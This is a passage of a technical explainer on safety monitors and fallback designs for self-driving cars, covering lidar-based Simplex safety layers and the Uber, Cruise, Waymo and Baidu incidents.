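The height grows with distance because the beams spread out. Beams 0.3° apart are 13 centimetres apart at 25 metres and 26 centimetres apart at 50 metres. An obstacle standing on the road is certain to be hit by two beams if it is twice as tall as the gap, which is 26 centimetres at 25 metres and 52 centimetres at 50 metres. Sometimes a single beam is enough, so the exact limit is lower. The researchers simplify the result to a straight line, y ≥ ax + b, where *y* is the obstacle's height, *x* is its distance, and *a* and *b* depend on the lidar.

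This limit determines how fast the car may drive. If the program always detects an obstacle early enough to leave a stopping distance *D*, the brakes deliver a deceleration *a*, and the reaction takes time *L*, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Bansal and colleagues calculate a maximum speed of 17.71 m/s (about 64 km/h) for the rear of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high, assuming braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 10 milliseconds. The delay is optimistic, because the longest measured times of the safety programs add up to 48 milliseconds. A 48-millisecond delay would reduce the maximum speed to about 17.4 m/s.

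The neural system drives the car as long as it reports every dangerous obstacle that the lidar program detects. If it misses one, the safety layer brakes. The researchers tested the lidar program and the complete system separately.

The researchers tested the lidar program on recordings from Waymo's cars in 16 clear-weather scenes, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles on a possible collision course. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of them as detected and flagged the other 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the program had detected in two pieces. They concluded that the program had missed nothing. The result is encouraging, but many of the labels show the same vehicles in successive images, so the number of independent tests is much smaller than 7,565.

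The complete system was tested in a simulator by removing a stationary vehicle from the neural system's output. At speeds below the limit, the safety layer avoided as many collisions as a car that braked from the first moment, but there were more collisions above the limit.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- **Visibility.** The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In haze, a range of 100 metres becomes 10, and the speed limit falls to about 12 m/s. In dense fog, only 1 metre remains. The program also needs to detect the road in front of an obstacle, and the simulated lidar's lowest beam reaches the road 3.9 metres away, so the guarantee no longer applies.
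- **Shape and surface.** The lidar may miss glass, very dark or mirror-like surfaces, and a thin sheet seen edge-on. A person lying on the road may be only 25 centimetres high, so the car would have to drive more slowly to guarantee stopping in time.
- **Movement.** The obstacle must be stationary or moving away.
- **False alarms.** The proof covers the separation of road and obstacles. It doesn't cover the later steps that remove false detections, so it sets no limit on needless braking.

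The safety layer also corrects only failures to detect an obstacle. If a deer jumps onto the road and the neural system misses it, the safety layer brakes. Once the neural system detects the deer, the safety layer returns control, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues defend this by arguing that hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another car, and that the lidar program can't make that judgement.

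*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the method to air taxis. It uses a simpler and more cautious rule, under which the program is certain to detect an obstacle only if two consecutive lidar points fall on it.

### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

Perception Simplex brakes too often because its safety layer has no information about where the lanes are. For example, it may stop for a parked car in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by letting the neural system and the safety layer exchange information.

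When the neural system plans an unsafe manoeuvre, the safety layer can send it the location of the missed obstacle and have it plan again. If the new plan passes the safety check, the car follows it; otherwise, the car brakes. As in other Simplex designs, this feedback is safe because the car never carries out an unchecked plan.

The other link is more controversial because it lets the safety layer use the network's lane detection. The safety layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for obstacles in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest. Safety standards normally prohibit a verified component from relying on an unverified one.

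Bansal and colleagues work out when a learned function is acceptable by drawing the system as a diagram, with arrows that show how errors can spread from one function to another. They then compare each learned function with the neural obstacle detector, whose errors the safety layer protects against.

| Relation to the obstacle detector | Example | May the safety layer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: no path of arrows leads from either one to the other | Lane detection | Yes |
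| Upstream: a path leads to the detector | Preparing the sensor data | No |
| Downstream: a path leads from the detector | Route planning | Not covered, because it would create a loop |

For an independent function, they prove that if lane detection is right and only the obstacle detector fails, the car stays as safe as with Perception Simplex. For an upstream function, they prove that the car can be less safe, because an error in preparing the sensor data could make the neural detector miss an obstacle and mislead the safety layer at the same time. This was impossible when the safety layer didn't use the prepared data.

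They also consider what happens when lane detection and obstacle detection are both wrong. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error makes the car unsafe directly, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so without protection, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The probability that the car becomes unsafe is then

- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with Synergistic Simplex
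- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) with no safety layer

Bansal and colleagues describe the extra risk as marginal, but its size depends entirely on the three probabilities. If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the results are 20%, 56% and 92%. Here, using the lane information nearly triples the risk from a double error.

The lane link was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, with an obstacle that the neural system had missed. Each design was run ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in a neighbouring lane.

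| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in neighbouring lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No car hit the obstacle in the neighbouring lane. The seven successful runs with Synergistic Simplex took about 15 seconds each, compared with 10.5 for the neural system alone. Synergistic Simplex clearly improved on Perception Simplex in one scenario, which had daylight, clear weather and no other traffic.

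The neural system in CARLA couldn't accept corrections from the safety layer, so the researchers tested that link in another simulator, nuPlan. The car got past the obstacle in its lane in 29 of 39 runs (74%) when the planner began to change lanes early enough. No test used both links in the same car.

The guarantee assumes that all sensors work, all obstacles are stationary and lane detection is correct. The assumption about stationary obstacles matters more once the safety layer treats neighbouring lanes as less dangerous. A car at 17.7 m/s needs about 2.4 seconds to stop, in which time a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 3.5 metres, roughly the width of a lane. Releasing the accelerator may not be enough if the pedestrian is about to step into the car's path.

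Bansal and colleagues compare the assumption about lanes to the usual assumption that the brakes work. They argue that a car needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway. But engineers develop brakes to a high safety integrity level, and nobody has verified the lane network. A lane error may leave time to correct the steering before the car hits anything, but there may not be enough time if the same error stops the safety layer from braking for an obstacle.

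### Are two outputs of one network independent?

In the CARLA tests, lane detection and obstacle detection both come from TransFuser++, a single network that processes camera images and lidar data. Bansal and colleagues call the two outputs independent because neither is calculated from the other. This meets their definition, which allows both outputs to depend on the same thing.

If the two outputs share internal layers, as is common in such networks, the diagram should include those layers with arrows to both outputs. An error in those layers can cause a missed obstacle and a wrong lane boundary together, and can then reach the safety layer through lane detection. The theorem on upstream functions rules out a direct connection between the shared layers and the safety layer, but this indirect connection lets the same kind of error through.

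The theorem on independent functions still holds, because it covers only cases in which lane detection is right. But those cases become a smaller share of the missed obstacles. Suppose the network misses an obstacle in 1% of encounters and gets the lanes wrong in 1%. If the errors are independent, both occur in 1 in 10,000 encounters. If 20% of the missed obstacles coincide with a lane error, both occur in 1 in 500, or 20 times as often.

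Low sun could hide both the lane markings and a grey car from the camera. Perception Simplex would still brake, because its lidar program doesn't use the camera. Synergistic Simplex might assign the grey car to the wrong lane and only release the accelerator.

The published experiments don't test whether obstacle detection and lane detection fail together. The researchers imitated a missed obstacle by recording the neural system's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present, and they assumed correct lane detection throughout. A more informative test would disturb the camera images or the network's internal layers and count how often both outputs were wrong at once. Without such a test, it is safer to treat outputs from the same network as dependent. The safety layer could instead get the lanes from a detailed map and satellite positioning, which low sun does not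 affect.

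## What is the safe state when stopping is itself dangerous?

The safety layer in Perception Simplex brakes when the neural system misses an obstacle, and most of the other monitors described so far also respond by stopping something. Stopping works for a metal-stamping press, which is safe when switched off. If a sensor fails, the controller cuts the power, a brake holds the ram, and the press can stand idle for a week. But stopping is not always enough even for a press, because a ram that has stopped on someone's hand must be raised again.

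An aircraft can't stop in the air, and another vehicle may hit a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway. Both need a backup that keeps working until they can stop somewhere safer.

| System | Where it has to get to | How long the backup must work |
|---|---|---|
| Stamping press | Nowhere | No time at all |
| Car on a motorway | The hard shoulder | About 15 seconds |
| Airliner over an ocean | The nearest suitable runway | Up to several hours |

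The longer this period lasts, the more reliable the backup has to be. Suppose a backup computer fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. Its chance of failing is about one in 2.4 million during a car's 15-second stop, but about one in 3,300 during an airliner's three-hour diversion. A car can therefore use a much simpler backup than an airliner, provided the backup is working when the car needs it.

For automated vehicles, the condition at the end of this period is called the minimal risk condition. Arizona's rules, quoted in a report by the NTSB (the US agency that investigates transport accidents), describe it as a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the term means only a stable, stopped condition, and the risk need not be the lowest possible.

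### Standby computers and ordered modes

A fail-operational design can switch to a spare that does the same job or continue with reduced functionality. Penha, Weiss and Stante describe a pattern for each in *Pattern-Based Approach for Designing Fail-operational Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*.

Their redundancy pattern records how many versions of a function there are, whether each is on hot, warm or cold standby, and the maximum takeover time. This time limit largely determines the kind of standby. In their example of an electronic brake, the system must detect a fault in the anti-lock function within 10 milliseconds and deactivate the faulty version within 20. The fault-tolerant time interval is 50 milliseconds, so if detection and deactivation happen one after the other, the spare has 20 milliseconds to take over and must already be running. A cold spare might be good enough for the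 headlights of a parked car.

Their other pattern is graceful degradation, in which the system moves down through modes with fewer and fewer functions. For each mode, the designer lists the components that still run, the faults that trigger the change, the time allowed for it, and the actions on entering and leaving. For example, adaptive cruise control uses radar to keep a distance from the car ahead. If the radar fails, the system switches off the adaptive function, notifies the driver and offers ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed. The driver must confirm before it starts.

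Ordinary cruise control works as a fallback because it doesn't need the radar. It does need a driver who watches the car ahead, so it would be useless in a car without one. The modes of a driverless car might look like this:

| Mode | What has failed | What the car still does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing | Completes the trip |
| Reduced | One of several cameras | Drives more slowly to a depot |
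| Pull over | The main computer | Follows a stored path to the shoulder, with radar to check for obstacles |
| Stop in lane | The main computer and the radar | Brakes gently along the stored path with its hazard lights on |

The system may move down this list at any time, but it should move up only after a repair or a check. Penha and colleagues give the example of a car with run-flat tyres, which must block its sport mode after a puncture until someone repairs the tyre.

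Penha and colleagues tested whether their tool could generate software designs from these patterns. They didn't build the brake or measure a takeover, so their examples can help specify a fallback but don't show that the fallback would work on the road.

### From detection to rest

Suppose the main computer of a driverless car fails at 30 metres per second. The car then has to go through these steps:

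1. **Detect the fault.** A watchdog notices after 100 milliseconds that no new commands have arrived. The car has travelled 3 metres.
2. **Transfer control.** The backup computer takes over the steering and brakes, and the hardware blocks any further commands from the main computer.
3. **Check what still works.** The backup tests the radar, brakes, steering and its own power supply.
4. **Choose a mode.** With working radar and a shoulder ahead, it selects "pull over".
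5. **Carry out the manoeuvre.** At a braking rate of 2 m/s², the car needs 15 seconds and 225 metres. If the radar also fails on the way, the backup switches to "stop in lane".
6. **Stay at rest.** The car holds its brakes, calls for help and doesn't move until someone has confirmed that it can.

In the fifth step, the backup needs a path to the shoulder, and it can't get one from the failed main computer. While the main computer is working, it therefore has to send the backup an updated path several times a second. The backup also needs its own radar, because a stored path can't account for a motorcycle that arrives just after the path was sent.

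A performance insufficiency is harder to handle than a computer that has failed. A neural network that has just missed a pedestrian is still running, and a pull-over manoeuvre would normally rely on the same network to check that the way is clear.

### Uber in Tempe: a person as the backup

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's report gives a detailed timeline:

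| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.2 | The system predicted that she would be in the car's path and recognised an emergency |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | The system suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually |
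| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

Perception failed first, although no sensor or computer reported a fault. The system never recognised the woman as a pedestrian, so it could not predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it also discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object.

The one-second suppression was part of the fallback. It applied to any emergency that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a sharper increase in braking than the system allowed. Uber had added it because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the system time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. A monitor that waits for several bad readings in a row works similarly, but here the wait used up almost all of the 1.2 seconds left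 before impact.

If a collision was still unavoidable after that second, the system did not brake hard just to reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away from her and travelling at 70 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment, with full force available at once, would have reduced the impact speed to just under 30 km/h. But the system also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s³, and with that limit the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h. Removing only the one-second wait would therefore have achieved little in this crash.

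The design relied on the operator as a hot standby, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond in time to avoid hitting her. It also notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, so Uber should have expected lapses of attention. Engineers test an electronic spare regularly, but Uber's supervisors seldom reviewed the videos that would have shown whether operators were watching the road. About five months before the crash, the company had also cut the crew from two people to one.

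Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, another possible backup, but Uber disabled it during automated driving because its radar might have interfered with Uber's. It was a separate system that did not depend on Uber's changing classifications. Volvo's simulations suggest that it might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's system could stay on. It gradually removed the suppression and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision. The company reported no increase in hard braking from false emergencies. This suggests that the suppression had provided little benefit, although the perception software had also changed.

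### Cruise in San Francisco: pulling over after a misjudged impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then moved again with the woman underneath. Koopman combined the timelines from two investigation reports:

1. The taxi hit the woman at about 30 km/h.
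2. It came to a stop 1.78 seconds after the impact.
3. About 0.05 seconds later, it began to pull over, and it dragged her for about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.
4. Within 5 seconds of the impact, remote staff connected to the taxi, which was already moving.
5. After 5.8 seconds, the taxi detected that a wheel was slipping and began to slow down.
6. After 8.8 seconds, it came to rest.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the taxi moved. After a collision, the software chose between staying put and pulling out of traffic, based partly on the location and apparent severity of the impact. In this case, it mistook the collision for a side impact and chose to pull over. This is graceful degradation with two possible end states, and a perception error led the software to choose the wrong one. The engineering investigation found no hardware or software failure, so the error was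 a performance insufficiency.

Besides the perception error, the design contributed by letting one uncertain judgement trigger a movement that could do irreversible harm. The taxi last classified the woman correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. It then planned a manoeuvre as if she were no longer there, although its left camera showed her legs throughout. The fallback relied on the same incorrect picture of the surroundings.

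Whether a stopped car should move depends on why it stopped. Suppose that after an unclear collision there is a 1% chance that someone is under the car, and moving would seriously injure them. Suppose also that waiting in the lane for 30 seconds causes an equally serious injury once in 10,000 cases. Moving is then 100 times as dangerous as waiting. But if the car stopped because a camera failed and nothing has touched it, there is almost no chance that someone is underneath, and pulling over is the better choice.

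Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after any detected collision. In this case, the staff connected in time to have prevented most of the dragging if the taxi had stayed put. They might not have understood the situation at once, though, since the video was slightly delayed and they described the event as a minor collision. Koopman suspects that heavy criticism of its taxis for blocking streets gave Cruise a reason to prefer moving.

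A check on whether the taxi was moving as commanded limited the harm. The trapped woman's body resisted the movement, one wheel spun, and the taxi detected the mismatch and switched to a degraded mode. Without this check, it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. Like a Monitor-Actuator, the check compares a command with its effect, so it worked without recognising a person or correctly diagnosing the problem. The response was slow, however, as the taxi took another three seconds to stop.

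Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and wrote an update that would have kept the taxi still. It estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. The accident was the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles of driving, according to the investigation report Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Ordinary driving was therefore unlikely to reveal the fault beforehand. The update corrects the response to one kind of collision, but a rule to wait after any contact would also cover kinds nobody has simulated.

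### Waymo in the dark: waiting for a person

Waiting for a person works less well when hundreds of cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

*Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. During a power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many requested confirmation that a backlog built up, and some blocked traffic while they waited.

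The design pattern that failed was remote assistance as a fallback for uncertain decisions. It was designed for a few cars at a time, and Waymo says it had worked in smaller power cuts. The company's account suggests that perception was not the main problem, since the cars usually recognised the unlit traffic lights and had a rule for handling them.

A simple calculation shows how quickly such a fallback can become overloaded. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and 20 remote staff, and each request takes a minute, so the staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour. Normally, each car asks once an hour, and almost nobody waits. In a power cut, each moving car asks three times an hour. The number of moving cars then settles at about

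1,200 / 3 = 400

The other 400 are standing still, each waiting about 20 minutes for an answer. The queue stops growing only because a stopped car makes no further requests. Doubling the staff to 40 or halving the number of requests would be just enough to clear the queue.

These figures are invented, but the real fleet was similar in size. Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* puts the fleet at more than 800 vehicles in the Bay Area. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports almost 1,600 stops of at least two minutes that day. People had to remove about 60 cars by hand, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the phone with the company.

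Waymo eventually paused the service and had the cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Sending 800 cars to the same few depots at once would have caused another traffic jam.

Waymo is also giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. Fewer requests will shorten the queue, but remote staff will check fewer crossings. Waymo's account doesn't include how often remote staff told a car not to go, so it's hard to judge how much safety those checks provided. The information about power cuts is also a new shared input, so an error or delay in it will affect every car in the area.

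### When a whole fleet stops

A safety analysis of one car may correctly conclude that stopping at the kerb, or even in a quiet street, carries little risk. It usually assumes that the surrounding traffic keeps moving, that a tow truck is available and that an ambulance can take another route. These assumptions are reasonable if one car in 1,000 stops, but not if half do. The power cut was a common cause affecting separate cars, like those that defeat redundant channels within one system.

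In Wuhan, China, the shared cause was apparently in the vehicles or the systems supporting them. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 driverless taxis operated by the technology company Baidu stopped one evening because of what the police called a "system malfunction". Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with fast traffic on both sides. One passenger's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger got out alone. Others were afraid to leave their cars. The police reported no injuries.

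The police did not explain the malfunction, so we can't tell from the Wuhan case whether perception played a part. The weakness of the fallback is clearer, because the cars on the ring road stopped in their lane, the last resort in a series of modes. Either the fault had disabled everything needed to pull over, or the design had no mode for doing so. The fallback then depended on staff who could not reach 100 places at once.

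Another fleet case occurred in San Francisco over the 4 July holiday in 2026. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, describes Waymo cars stuck in gridlock. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic, and that one drove over a lit firework and caught fire. The firework incident raises a question about perception or planning, but the flat batteries are a problem with the fallback. Every fallback mode except stopping needs energy, so a car must leave for a charger while it still has enough charge for the slowest likely journey. A car that uses 2 kilowatts while standing in traffic loses 10 kilowatt-hours in five hours without getting any closer to a charger.

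San Francisco now uses virtual boundaries to keep driverless taxis away from large events, according to GSMinfo. This reduces the number of cars that can get stuck together, but it works only for planned events. An operator could also limit how many cars work in one district, or keep enough remote staff for the worst hour rather than the average one. Both are expensive, because most of that capacity would be idle on a normal day.

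More remote staff would not help if the cars couldn't reach them. A large earthquake could put out traffic lights, block roads and damage the mobile network at the same time, leaving the cars without their remote fallback when they most needed it. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman's view that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars will handle an earthquake properly. A fairly simple test could provide part of that proof. An operator would cut the connection to a large group of cars on closed roads with dark traffic lights and count how many reach the kerb without help.
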